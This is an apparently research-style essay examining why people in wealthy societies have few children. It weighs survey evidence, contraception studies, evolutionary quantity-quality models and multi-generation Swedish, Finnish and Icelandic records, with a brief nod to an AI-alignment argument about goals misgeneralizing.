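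Cost is the most common reason people give for having fewer children than their ideal. Every Korean in the survey who had fewer mentioned it. In Japan, an insurance company asks parents of young children each year whether they want another. Among parents with one child, the share who wanted a second fell from 56.9 percent in 2020 to 28.2 percent in 2026, but 66.4 percent said they would consider it if circumstances improved, mainly if they earned more or prices rose more slowly (*Parents Wanting 2nd Child in Japan Halved in 6 Yrs* (2026)). These parents are poor evidence of satiation because they stopped, or expect to stop, while they still wanted more children.

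Some people are childless because they prefer to be. *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (Cohen 2026) examines a Pew survey that asked childless adults for their reasons. Most of the important reasons were preferences, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more. This is evidence against a universal desire for children, but it doesn't show how many children would satisfy the people who do want them.

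Even if every European woman had the 2.2 children that the surveys call ideal, families would still be small.

### People who stop at two with means to spare

We learn more from people who have two children and could easily afford a third but don't have one. The biggest American lottery winners had hardly any extra children, which is much more consistent with a desire that can be satisfied than with an unlimited one.

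Parents' limited attention better explains why rich people don't have twenty children than why so many have two. Suppose a child needs ten hours a week of a parent's undivided attention, and the parents have thirty to give. They will stop at three however rich they become, even if they would love to have ten. But a lottery winner who leaves a full-time job gains about forty hours a week, enough for four more children at that rate, and hardly any winners used the time this way.

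Surveys disagree on whether people with more money or education want larger families. In a 2018 Gallup poll, Americans with higher incomes or college degrees named smaller ideal family sizes. However, *Do the More-Educated Prefer Smaller Families?* (Heiland, Prskawetz and Sanderson, 2005) found that more-educated people in West Germany were more likely than those with average schooling to prefer three or more children over two. Neither result suggests that richer or more-educated people typically want very large families.

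### Is two just a social norm?

Perhaps people stop at two because everyone around them does, and a larger family would seem strange. In that case, the family size people consider ideal should change as customs change, even if human nature stays the same.

Americans' average ideal family size stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 children until 1967, then fell to 2.8 by 1973. Gallup links the drop to changing norms and to fear of overpopulation after the 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*. The share of Americans who favored at least three children fell from 64 percent in 1936 to below 30 percent in 1986, and has since recovered to 42 percent (Gallup). These changes are too fast to be genetic. In Japan, unmarried people wanted an average of 1.56 children in 2021, a drop of 0.2 or more in four years.

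Hardship, as well as norms, can change the family size people call ideal. According to N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe*, ideal family size fell in Greece but stayed stable in Italy during the recession that began in 2008. Stated ideals are therefore not a pure measure of how many children people would want if children cost nothing.

Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have more than six children on average, even though the country is rich and contraception is easy to get. They are unlikely to have been born with a much stronger desire for children than other Israelis, so their way of life probably raises the number they want or are content to have. If people do have a natural stopping point, it must be able to shift with the way they live.

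An American experiment also counts against a precise stopping point at two. Behrman, Marshall and Keusch, in *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, showed 1,785 women aged 18 to 35 descriptions of imaginary families and asked which they preferred. The families differed in number of children, income, working hours, marital status and available government support. The women did not significantly prefer two children to none, one or three, though they clearly preferred two to four. Being married and able to pay the bills mattered more to them than having two children. If two were a powerful norm or the exact number that satisfied most people, the women should have preferred it to the other numbers. Instead, they seemed fairly content with any number up to three.

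Custom could affect how many children people have, for example by raising how much parents expect to spend on each child. A norm of two seems less likely to be suppressing a strong, widespread desire for ten. People often break norms against adultery and greed, frequently in secret, because they badly want what the norms forbid. A man who secretly wanted dozens of children could apply to a Danish sperm bank that lets donors stay anonymous, but very few men do.

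## Does contraception explain low fertility?

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, but it doesn't explain why they want so few. Genevan patricians and French dukes had small families long before modern contraceptives existed, and in a recent experiment in Burkina Faso, giving women free contraceptives had no effect on births. Contraceptives have mostly made it easier for people to stop having children when they already wanted to, though they have also prevented many accidental births.

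### The standard account

According to a common account in evolutionary psychology, people didn't need to want descendants in order to have them, because wanting sex was enough. Without effective contraception, men who had more sex with more women had more children on average, so the desire for sex spread. That desire is as strong as ever, but with contraception it no longer leads to births. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, defends this account and adds that men's brains have difficulty comprehending modern contraception. This is hard to believe of men who buy condoms to prevent pregnancy.

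Yudkowsky applied a version of this account to AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that human behavior stayed in line with reproductive fitness even after people began farming, but that many of the conditions tying it to reproduction failed at once when people quickly acquired contraception and much other technology. He takes this as a warning about AI systems whose abilities grow quickly. Contraception is only one of the causes he lists, along with cultural change and people's growing habit of reflecting on themselves.

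### Status and potential conceptions

The best-known test of the account comes from Quebec. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, compared men's social status with their number of children and with the number of conceptions they would have caused if nobody had used contraception. He estimated the potential conceptions from what men reported about their sex lives:

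N = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ]

Here p is the chance that one act of sex leads to conception, Pᵢ is the number of times the man had sex with partner i, and the sum runs over all his partners. The term (1 − p)^Pᵢ is the chance that partner i does not conceive. If p is 0.03, a man who has sex a hundred times with one woman has 0.95 potential conceptions, because she can hardly become pregnant twice in the same period. If he has sex ten times with each of ten women, he has 2.6.

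Status had no correlation with the number of children men had, but its correlation with potential conceptions was 0.16 overall and 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children without contraception and monogamy.

Pérusse's evidence was weak, as several commentators pointed out at the time. He called his sample representative, but according to Kanazawa it consisted of 433 people recruited through the acquaintances of students at two universities, and some of the groups he analyzed had as few as eight members. He also reported that status explained up to 62 percent of the variation in potential conceptions, but the overall correlation was 0.16, which means status explained less than 3 percent of the variation in the whole sample (0.16² = 0.026).

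Kanazawa repeated the test with better data, from national surveys of Americans between 1988 and 1996. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more sexual partners since age 18 and more frequent sex, after he adjusted for age, race, religion and marriage. They were no more likely than other men to pay for sex. Among unmarried women, income made no difference to the number of partners. But the effects on men were small. For unmarried men, an increase of one standard deviation in income went with less than a tenth of a standard deviation more partners over five years.

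So status probably still brings men somewhat more sex, but in these samples it did not bring them more children. However, the formula assumes people would have behaved the same way without contraceptives. A single man with six partners in a year might have had only one partner, or none, if each woman had risked pregnancy, so potential conceptions are a poor guide to how many children he would have had.

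The Quebec study also does little to explain why a married couple who have sex for twenty years have only two children. They have to decide to use contraception, and to stop using it when they want a baby, so to explain their small family we need to know how many children they want.

### Unintended pregnancies

Many pregnancies are still accidents. *Unintended pregnancy and gender inequality worldwide* estimates that there were 121 million unintended pregnancies a year between 2015 and 2019, or 64 for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 49. The rate was 39 in high-income European countries and 91 in sub-Saharan Africa.

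But most births are intended. According to *Abortion and mental health outcomes*, about 48 percent of the world's pregnancies are unintended, and 61 percent of those end in abortion. So out of every hundred pregnancies, 52 are intended, 29 are unintended and end in abortion, and 19 are unintended and continue. If we ignore miscarriages, about 73 percent of births (52 of 71) come from intended pregnancies. Some of the other births just came earlier than the parents had planned. Unintended pregnancies alone would therefore produce far fewer children than people have.

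A fall in undesired births also explains little of the recent fertility decline in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. *Undesired Births, Contraception, and Abortion Before and After the Cairo Consensus* reports that the total fertility rate there fell from 1.8 in 1990 to 1.4 in 2024. Spread over 35 childbearing years, this is a drop from about 51 to 40 births a year per 1,000 women. Over roughly the same period, undesired births fell only from 22 to 20 a year per 1,000 women who wanted to avoid pregnancy. Unless the share of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy fell a lot, the fall in undesired births can account for at most about two of the 11 fewer births a year per 1,000 women.

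Unintended pregnancies may have mattered more in the United States, where their rate fell between 2010 and 2019, according to CDC's *U.S. Pregnancy Rates Drop During Last Decade* (2023).

### Desired family size in developing countries

The economist Lant Pritchett argues in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that women in high-fertility countries have large families mostly because they want them. He used surveys from dozens of developing countries to calculate what each country's fertility would be without the births that exceeded women's desired family size. This desired fertility explained about 90 percent of the differences in actual fertility between countries, and actual fertility was about one child higher in countries where desired fertility was one child higher.

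A mother of six may not want to admit that she wished for only four, so Pritchett repeated the analysis using women's answers about the future, such as the share of mothers of four who wanted no more children. A mother can say she wants no more without implying that she regrets any she already has. Using these answers hardly changed the results.

Pritchett also argued that contraceptives cost too little to determine family size. He estimated that raising a child costs a poor family about a hundred times as much as avoiding a birth, so the price of contraceptives is unlikely to make parents have a child they don't want.

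The use of contraceptives is also distinct from their availability. Pritchett cites a study of Indonesia, where fertility fell by a quarter between 1982 and 1987. Greater use of contraception accounted for 75 percent of the fall, but the government's efforts to supply it accounted for only 4 to 8 percent of it. Contraceptive use rose mostly because couples had come to want fewer children.

The demographer John Bongaarts objects that differences between countries at one time are a poor guide to changes within them. *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility* (Bongaarts 2021) compared early and late surveys from 54 developing countries. The average survey years were 1996 and 2014.

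| Region | Fall in births per woman | Fall in wanted births | Fall in unwanted births | Share of the fall due to unwanted births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 countries | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Asia, Latin America and North Africa | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 65% |

Two earlier studies that Bongaarts cites estimated the overall share at 26 and 47 percent. He attributes the difference between regions to how far fertility has already fallen. Women who want eight children need nearly all their fertile years to have them, so they have little time for unwanted births. When women begin to want four, they spend many more years at risk of an unwanted pregnancy, and it takes a while before the use of contraception and abortion rises enough to offset that risk.

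These results are consistent with Pritchett's comparison between countries, but they undermine his claim that unwanted births play almost no part in the decline. Contraception accounts for only some of the prevented births, however. *The Impact of Contraception and Abortion on Undesired Births* (Bearak and Kantorova, 2025) found that abortion contributed more than contraception to the trend in Asia, about as much in Latin America, and less in Africa.

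### Experiments with free contraceptives

In 1975, a project in the Matlab region of Bangladesh delivered free pills and condoms to every household in randomly chosen villages. In the second year, fertility was 1.8 percent higher there than in the comparison villages. If a lack of contraceptives had been keeping families large, fertility should have been lower in the villages that received them.

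A second project in Matlab began in 1977 and worked much better. An educated local woman visited each married woman every two weeks, offered a choice of methods, and helped with side effects and disapproving relatives. By 1980, women in these villages had a total fertility rate of 5.1, compared with 6.7 elsewhere. Pritchett, who describes both projects, says the second was far too expensive to copy nationwide. Its results show that some women wanted fewer births and that the price of contraceptives had not been the only obstacle. But regular visits from a respected neighbor who used contraception herself may also have changed how many children women wanted. De Silva and Tenreyro note that population programs elsewhere likewise both supplied contraceptives and promoted smaller families.

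The experiment in Burkina Faso ran from 2018 to 2021 and covered 14,545 rural households (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025, *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*). Some women received vouchers for free contraception for three years, while others received a 10 percent discount. The free vouchers did not reduce births, and the results were precise enough to rule out even a modest effect. J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* reports no effect even among women who had said they couldn't afford contraceptives. About 92 percent of participants wanted more children, and many wanted six.

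Women who want many children can also find contraception useful. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, describe women in rural Gambia who use it to recover between births so that they can have more children later.

None of these experiments took place in a country where people typically want two children. Reliable contraception probably matters more in such countries, because a couple who want two children have to avoid pregnancy for most of their fertile years.

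### Sotala's three desires

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that the standard account is wrong about human nature as well as contraception. A desire for sex could never have been enough, he says, because a newborn dies within days without care. People also evolved desires to have children and to care for them, which they weigh against everything else they want. In his view, people have always adjusted the size of their families to circumstances. Foragers had fewer children because small children were a burden on the move, while farmers had more because children could work. Where people lacked contraceptives, they could kill unwanted infants or let them die of neglect. He sees contraception as a less terrible way for modern couples to limit the size of their families.

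Sotala's evidence comes mainly from a textbook, David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*, and fieldwork supports only part of his argument. Lancy cites the Tapirapé of Brazil, who allowed three children per family, as foragers, but the anthropologist Charles Wagley, who lived with them, described people who grew crops in forest clearings. The Ache of Paraguay did live by foraging, and they killed about a fifth of their children. Many of those killed had lost a parent. But Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that Ache women had about eight births each while they lived in the forest, which would leave each woman about six children after these killings, before deaths from other causes.

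Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Women who had not yet settled with a lasting partner often buried their newborns. Some of these women were probably delaying motherhood until they had help, and they may have raised as many children in the end as they would have otherwise.

Foragers had modestly fewer births than farmers on average. In a 1993 comparison of traditional societies, Gillian Bentley and colleagues put the averages at about 5.6 births per woman for foragers and 6.6 for intensive farmers. This difference need not reflect choice. The !Kung of southern Africa had only about 4.7 births per woman, but Nancy Howell found very few infanticides among them. Prolonged breastfeeding, hard physical work and infertility could all have kept births down without anyone wanting a small family.

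Sotala is right that people could limit their families before modern contraception, and that sex alone doesn't explain why they raised children. He is less convincing when he says that people still behave as they always did. A forager who abandoned a baby often could not have kept it alive without endangering an older child, whereas a rich couple who stop at two could easily raise a third. When a commenter objected that the old drives remain but now lead to fewer children, Sotala agreed. He rejects the stronger claim that modern behavior has nothing to do with what selection favored.

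### How much contraception changed

A drop in unwanted births accounts for perhaps a quarter to a half of the fertility decline in developing countries since the 1990s, and both contraception and abortion contributed to that drop. Contraceptives may also have lowered fertility indirectly, by encouraging people to think of family size as something they could choose.

Modern contraceptives probably changed people's sex lives more than the size of their families. People in rich countries wanted small families before these contraceptives were available. Britain's landed gentry, for example, already had small families two decades before the pill. Modern contraceptives let couples keep their families small without withdrawal or long abstinence, and reduced the number of unplanned pregnancies.

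To the extent that contraception caused low fertility, the sex drive misgeneralized, since people still pursue sex as competently as ever but it no longer leads to children. To the extent that people wanted fewer children, the desire for children is a poor proxy for genetic success if two are enough to satisfy it. The evidence on desired family size mainly supports the second explanation.

Contraception may have left both the sex drive and the wish for children unable to keep fertility high. As long as sex reliably led to pregnancy, a woman who didn't much want a fifth child would often have one anyway, and would usually come to love it. A stronger wish for a fifth child would have added few births, so natural selection would have favored it only weakly. Few couples want a fifth child, and with good contraception the rest can avoid having one.

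## Could small families serve long-run genetic success?

A couple with two children could end up with more descendants than a couple with six if their two children did well enough to raise large families, but this probably doesn't usually happen. When researchers followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes, they found that small families led to richer and better-educated descendants, but not to more of them. If small families did usually lead to more descendants, they would not show that people have stopped serving natural selection's objective.

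### Lack's birds

The ornithologist David Lack concluded that birds' clutches should match the largest number of young that the parents can usually feed. If a bird lays more eggs than that, so many chicks starve that fewer survive in total. Lack reasoned that selection works on individuals, so birds that raised fewer young than they could would soon lose out to birds that raised more. Some biologists had supposed instead that birds with high mortality laid large clutches to keep the species going.

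Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe how biologists tested Lack's hypothesis by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If Lack was right, parents left with their original number should raise the most survivors. Some studies found this, but in others, parents with extra chicks raised more. One reason birds lay fewer eggs than they could raise in a season is that most breed more than once. Kestrels with enlarged broods raise more young that season but are more likely to die afterwards, so they raise fewer over their lives.

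Lack's work helped found life-history theory, which explains how organisms divide limited time and energy among growing, staying alive, finding mates and raising young. The theory includes the quantity-quality tradeoff between having more children and investing more in each. Biologists define a child's "quality" as its ability to survive and reproduce, while economists use the word more loosely, for things like education and earnings. In modern societies, parents may be able to raise a child's earnings without gaining more grandchildren.

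### A model of family size

Suppose parents divide resources R equally among n children. A child needs at least x0 to reproduce at all, and beyond that point each extra unit helps less than the one before. We can represent this by making each child's later reproduction proportional to 1 − x0·n/R. The number of grandchildren is then proportional to

G = n(1 − x0·n/R)

Each additional child raises n but leaves less for the others. The derivative of G is 1 − 2x0·n/R, which is zero when n = R/(2x0), so this is the best number of children. Each child then gets twice the minimum. With R = 12, the results are:

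| Children | G when x0 = 1 | G when x0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 0 |

Parents get the most grandchildren by having six children when each child needs little, but by having only two when each needs three times as much.

But the best number also rises with wealth. If R grows tenfold and x0 stays at 3, parents should have twenty children instead of two. Two remains the best number only if x0 also grows tenfold, to 30. Anyone who thinks millionaires serve their genetic success by having two children therefore has to explain why millionaires' children need so much to reproduce when bus drivers' children manage with much less.

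### Models in which small families pay off

Hill and Reeve (2005) observe in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games* that earlier attempts to show how selection could make richer people have fewer children had all predicted the opposite.

One idea is that wealth grows when parents keep it together. The anthropologist Alan Rogers pointed out in 1990 that someone who inherits a large estate is likely to earn more than a pauper. If leaving a child a dollar helps her earn another, the inheritance is worth more than a dollar. A fortune that passes undivided through several generations might therefore eventually support more descendants than one that the first generation splits six ways. But some generation has to use the fortune to raise more children. If every generation stops at two to preserve it, the family never gains the extra descendants. Collins,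 in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, raises this objection to quality-based explanations in general, arguing that if investing in quality increases fitness, it must eventually lead to more children.

Hill and Reeve's own answer uses game theory. What a child needs to compete depends on what other parents spend, so spending can escalate. We can illustrate this by setting x0 in the simple model to 60 percent of what the average parent spent per child a generation earlier. The best amount to spend is twice x0, so each generation spends 20 percent more per child than the last. With constant resources, families would shrink from six children to two in about six generations. Every couple would be doing the best it could for its own lineage, given what other couples spent. The argument works only if children who fall behind in this competition have fewer children themselves.

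The anthropologist Ruth Mace has emphasized inheritance. Among some East African herders, a man needs livestock to marry, and men with many brothers have fewer children, while having more sisters doesn't have this effect. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also describe a natural experiment in rural Ethiopia. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where land was inherited, but siblings had little effect on how many children people had where the government had redistributed land.

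These cases show that dividing property can reduce descendants' reproduction. But parents in such societies have usually favored some heirs rather than having fewer children. A landowner could leave the farm to one son and let the others join the army or the church, and if the heir died, another son could replace him. Mace suggests in *When not to have another baby* (2014) that such unequal treatment may have made large families easier to manage. A modern millionaire could do the same, since his younger children would have no trouble surviving without a share of the fortune. Mace leaves open whether competition between siblings in rich countries is strong enough to affect fitness, and whether modern conditions have lasted long enough for selection to adapt people to them.

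### Kaplan's embodied capital theory

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan thinks that modern parents follow an old rule for investing in children that no longer maximizes descendants. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, base this view on embodied capital, meaning the strength, skill, knowledge and health that a person builds up and that help them produce more later. Foragers live on foods that are hard to get, and they need years to learn how to get them. Their children eat more than they produce until their late teens or early adulthood, and adults' skill at getting the hardest foods doesn't peak until their mid-thirties. Parents who were good at judging how much their children would gain from learning therefore tended to have more descendants.

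Nearly all of foragers' wealth was food, and well-fed women conceive more easily, so their wealth led to children without anyone needing to decide that it should. Having more money does not raise a woman's fertility in this way, and nothing else ensures that wealth held outside the body leads to births.

Modern labor markets reward education. In 1958, American men with graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only elementary schooling, and in 1990 they earned more than 3.5 times as much. Lower mortality also makes education more worthwhile, because more children live to use it. On Kaplan's account, parents respond much as foragers would to a valuable new skill, by investing more in each child and having fewer. They also spend longer in education themselves, which delays childbearing. Kaplan and colleagues think this delay, more than a wish for fewer than two children,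 explains why many educated Americans end up below replacement fertility.

To test these ideas, Kaplan's team interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993, and 1,325 of them again at length. In an analysis published in 1995, men with more children also had more grandchildren, even at the largest family sizes. The men with small families had therefore not gained grandchildren by having fewer children.

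The 2002 paper examined what the men spent on their children's education. Among children who went to college, each additional child the father had with the same woman lowered the odds that he helped pay by about 19 percent (e^−0.21 = 0.81). Fathers who did pay gave less to each child when they had more of them. But the number of these full siblings had no significant effect on whether a child went to college, so spreading the money more thinly did no clear harm to attendance. Children whose parents were still together had roughly twice the odds of going, and richer and better-educated fathers also sent more of their children.

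The survey also supports Kaplan's emphasis on delay. Among couples with two children, the wife's education had no direct effect on the chance of a third birth once the researchers took her age into account. Educated women had fewer third children because they were older when they had their second. Kaplan and colleagues don't regard these results as a definitive test, partly because they did some of the analyses before working out the hypotheses.

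Kaplan's theory also depends on children costing richer parents more, and a British study offers some support for this. In *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, Lawson and Mace (2010) used questionnaires in which more than 11,000 mothers around Bristol reported how hard it was to afford food, heating, rent, clothes and things for their child. Poorer mothers reported the largest increase in hardship when they went from one child to two. For every further child, however, relatively wealthy and well-educated mothers reported the larger increase.

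Lawson and Mace think that the welfare state may explain this. It guarantees every child basic schooling and health care, so a poor family's fourth child takes little of either from the first three. Rich parents also pay for extras, such as private schooling, which they have to divide among their children. Richer parents may therefore behave as if x0 rose with their wealth. But people don't need private schooling to have children, so the parents' idea of a good start in life has risen, rather than x0 itself.

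### Four generations of Swedes

To test whether small families increase long-run genetic success, researchers have to follow descendants for several generations. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson did this for babies born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Of the 14,192 recorded births, they studied 13,672 people, excluding those they could not trace and those who had emigrated permanently. They used national registers to identify all biological descendants born by the end of 2009. The original babies' parents had 3.2 children on average, and the babies grew up to have 1.7.

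Goodman and colleagues compared people from families of different sizes. They measured social success by school marks, university entrance and family income, and reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. The table gives some of the raw figures.

| Outcome | From families with 1–2 children | From families with 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Entered university: people born 1915–1929 | 14.8% | 4.0% |
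| Entered university: their children | 37.0% | 27.9% |
| Entered university: their grandchildren | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Survived to 16: people born 1915–1929 | 90.4% | 87.1% |
| Average number of children: people born 1915–1929 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Average number of children: their children | 1.78 | 1.86 |

Small families helped people get ahead. After adjustment for parents' occupation and other differences, people from the largest families had lower incomes than people from the smallest, and their school marks were a third of a standard deviation lower. People whose parents had high status benefited more from a small family. Some of the difference in education persisted for two more generations, but the difference in income had disappeared by the grandchildren's generation.

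*Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) found that having many older siblings harmed people's education more than having many younger ones, but found no such difference for income.

Small families brought no similar gain in reproduction. People from the smallest and the largest families had the same number of children on average, so parents with seven children had about 11.6 grandchildren (7 × 1.65) and parents with two had about 3.3. In the next generation, the large family's lead grew slightly, to about 21 great-grandchildren compared with about 6.

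High status didn't bring a lasting advantage either. Sons and daughters of managers and professionals had 1.85 children on average, compared with 1.62 for those of unskilled workers, mainly because fewer of the sons remained childless. Among the grandchildren, the averages were 1.80 and 1.84. Families that had fewer children to gain status therefore did not make up the difference in later generations.

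The team also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children the descendant could expect to have at Swedish birth and death rates in 2009, given the descendant's age, sex and number of children so far. They multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, which is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild, and added up the results. A young granddaughter who could expect 1.8 children would contribute 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45. There are other ways to define fitness, but this one measures what small families should increase if the adaptive models are right.

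Estimated fitness rose in almost a straight line with the number of children people had, whatever their parents' status. If two or three children had been best, fitness would have fallen beyond that number, but it didn't even level off. This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.84 between number of children and estimated fitness. People without children can't have grandchildren, so the two measures would be correlated even if there were a considerable tradeoff.

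People chose how many children to have, which could have hidden a tradeoff. If the healthiest parents or those with the most helpful relatives had the largest families, their children might have done well despite having many siblings. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for the parents' occupation and the mother's age and marital status, but not for everything that might matter. Still, the larger families had more than three times as many grandchildren, so the hidden disadvantage of a large family would have to be enormous to make two children better than seven.

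The results come from one part of Sweden, which has an unusually generous welfare state. Goodman and colleagues expect large families to be a greater social disadvantage in less equal countries. Large families might also be a greater reproductive disadvantage there, but the Albuquerque results show no sign of this in the United States.

### Finland and Iceland before small families

In the past, having more children sometimes reduced the average number of grandchildren per child. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to trace 437 Finnish women born between 1709 and 1815, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren. Among women whose families owned no land, each birth beyond about the seventh added fewer grandchildren than the one before, because a smaller share of their children survived to have children of their own.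 Landowning women kept gaining grandchildren. They also lost a larger share of their children when they had more births, but the survivors had larger families.

The landless Finns fit Lack's reasoning quite well, since they averaged close to the number of births at which the returns began to fall, but that number was about seven rather than two. The richer, landowning women benefited more from additional children than landless women did, as the simple model predicts.

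*Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) analyzed a genealogy of 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. Each additional sibling was associated with 0.07 fewer children and about nine months less life. Each child was worse off, but parents with larger families still had more grandchildren. Only children had 2.71 children on average, while people with six siblings had 2.37, so parents of one child had 2.71 grandchildren and parents of seven had about 16.6 (7 × 2.37). If the average kept falling by 0.07 per sibling, parents of n children would have n(2.71 − 0.07(n − 1)) grandchildren, which is highest when n is about twenty.

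Even this small reduction in child survival may be overstated, because parents who lost children may have had more to replace them. But the genealogy does not record wealth, and if richer couples had more children, the true reduction could be larger than it appears.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder's review of farming populations before the demographic transition supports the findings of these two studies. They found only one study in which the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. In all the others, more births meant more survivors, although the gains often shrank as births increased. They conclude that the tradeoff explains little of the variation in fertility before modern times.

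Much of the disadvantage of having a large family used to come from children's deaths, which are now rare. More than 99 percent of the children of the Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 survived to 16, regardless of how large their grandparents' families had been. Modern parents therefore have less reason than Finnish farmworkers did to limit births in order to have more grandchildren, yet they have far fewer children.

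### Rare catastrophes and longer horizons

Defenders of the adaptive view can reply that four generations are too few. James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed in 1999 that status might help families mainly in crises. If famines or epidemics kill mostly poor people, a family that puts its resources into status instead of births could have fewer descendants than others for generations and still have more after the next disaster. In a model from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Orlov found that when such disasters are severe enough, investing in status is the best strategy regardless of the size of the earnings gap between more and less educated people.

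This is possible in principle, but the disasters would have to be very selective. Suppose a large-family lineage grows by a factor of b in each ordinary generation and a small-family lineage by a factor of a. A disaster strikes every T generations and leaves a fraction t of the large lineage alive and a fraction s of the small one. The small lineage does better in the long run only if

s/t > (b/a)^T

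If the large-family lineage has 20 percent more children per generation and disasters come every four generations, members of the small-family lineage must be about twice as likely to survive each disaster to keep pace (1.2⁴ = 2.07). If disasters come every ten generations, they must be about six times as likely to survive. Families of seven exceed families of two by far more than 20 percent.

The Swedish results also show that, by the third generation, the descendants of small families were only slightly more likely to go to university than those of large families and were no richer, so the two groups would differ little in status if a disaster came later. A lineage could stay ahead by having few children in every generation, but it would keep shrinking. With 1.5 children per couple, it would lose a quarter of its genetic contribution each generation and have about 6 percent of it left after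 ten (0.75¹⁰ = 0.056).

Researchers could test the idea with historical records of families' sizes and wealth before a disaster and a count of their living descendants several generations after it. The Finnish registers record who owned land, and Finland had a severe famine in the 1860s. Iceland's genealogy covers the Laki eruption of 1783, after which about a fifth of the population died, but researchers would have to add information on wealth from other sources. If Boone and Kessler are right, small, high-status families should have more living descendants than equally wealthy large ones, even after counting the births they gave up in the generations between disasters. Following the Uppsala families for longer would be a good test of the inheritance models, but it would test Boone and Kessler's idea only if a disaster happened.

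## Do people learn to have small families from one another?

People seem to learn from one another how many children to have. This helps explain why small families spread so quickly, but not why anyone started having them. The Swedish records suggest that small families don't leave more descendants even after several generations, so it is odd that people in nearly every society have come to prefer them. Natural selection may have favored copying other people because copying usually helps, and people may then have copied a custom that lowers fitness.

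In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), the anthropologist Heidi Colleran distinguishes between how low fertility starts, spreads and persists. An explanation can account for one of these but not another. For example, the cost of dowries might have led a few noble families to have fewer children, and people who paid no dowries might then have imitated them.

### Copying admired people

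Working everything out by trial and error is slow and sometimes fatal, so people copy one another. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy the habits of admired people, including habits that did not cause their success. A young forager can see which hunter brings home the most meat, but he can't easily tell whether the hunter's arrows, patience or charms are the reason, so he copies all three.

Suppose a man copies ten habits from other people, of which nine each add 2 percent to his number of surviving children and one takes away 10 percent. He still has about 8 percent more surviving children than if he had copied nobody, so selection favors the tendency to copy even though it spreads a harmful habit. If conditions change and the tenth habit now halves his number of surviving children, he would have more if he copied nobody. But selection would need many generations to weaken the tendency.

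Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the theory of cultural evolution, applied this idea to fertility in the 1980s. As Colleran explains their argument, only one person can become chief executive of a company, but most people can become parents. People who hold prestigious positions have often had fewer children in order to win them, and others see more of them than of the average parent. A teacher who has one child but takes thirty new pupils a year for thirty years has 900 chances to pass on her ambitions. She needn't mention family size, because pupils who want a career like hers will study for longer and start their families later. A way of life can therefore spread even if the people who follow it have fewer children than average.

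As Colleran points out, most models of this process assume that high-status people have few children, so they can't explain why European elites limited births first. It is also hard to tell imitation from calculation. A father who notices that his prosperous neighbor stopped at two children may be copying a man he admires, or he may have learned that having fewer children makes it easier to pay for university.

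### Copying the majority

Conformity, in this theory, means being disproportionately likely to do what most people do. If a share p of people have small families, Boyd and Richerson's simplest model gives the change in each generation as

D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of conformity. The last term is negative when p is below one half. With D = 0.3, a share of 20 percent falls to about 17 percent, while a share of 60 percent rises to about 61 percent. Conformity therefore protects large families as long as they are the custom, and small families after that. Something else has to get small families past the halfway point.

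Schooling could spread a preference for small families. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, children learn from their parents to value education, then pick up the preference from their teachers. In a related model by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, the preference can take over even against strong natural selection, provided that people learn a lot from their peers and conformity is weak.

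### Fewer relatives to talk to

A woman's mother has a genetic interest in her having children, but her colleagues do not. In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) suggest that relatives and non-relatives mostly repeat the same customs, but relatives encourage births slightly more. When people move away for work and education, they hear less from relatives, and the customs gradually change.

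In Newson's model, each young person learns from one parent, who stands for relatives in general, and one unrelated adult. A is the weight of the parent's influence, and p is the share of adults who favor large families. A parent who favors small families nevertheless teaches the large-family norm with probability B₁, and an unrelated adult who favors large families teaches the small-family norm with probability B₂. In the next generation, the share is

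p + A·B₁(1 − p) − (1 − A)·B₂·p

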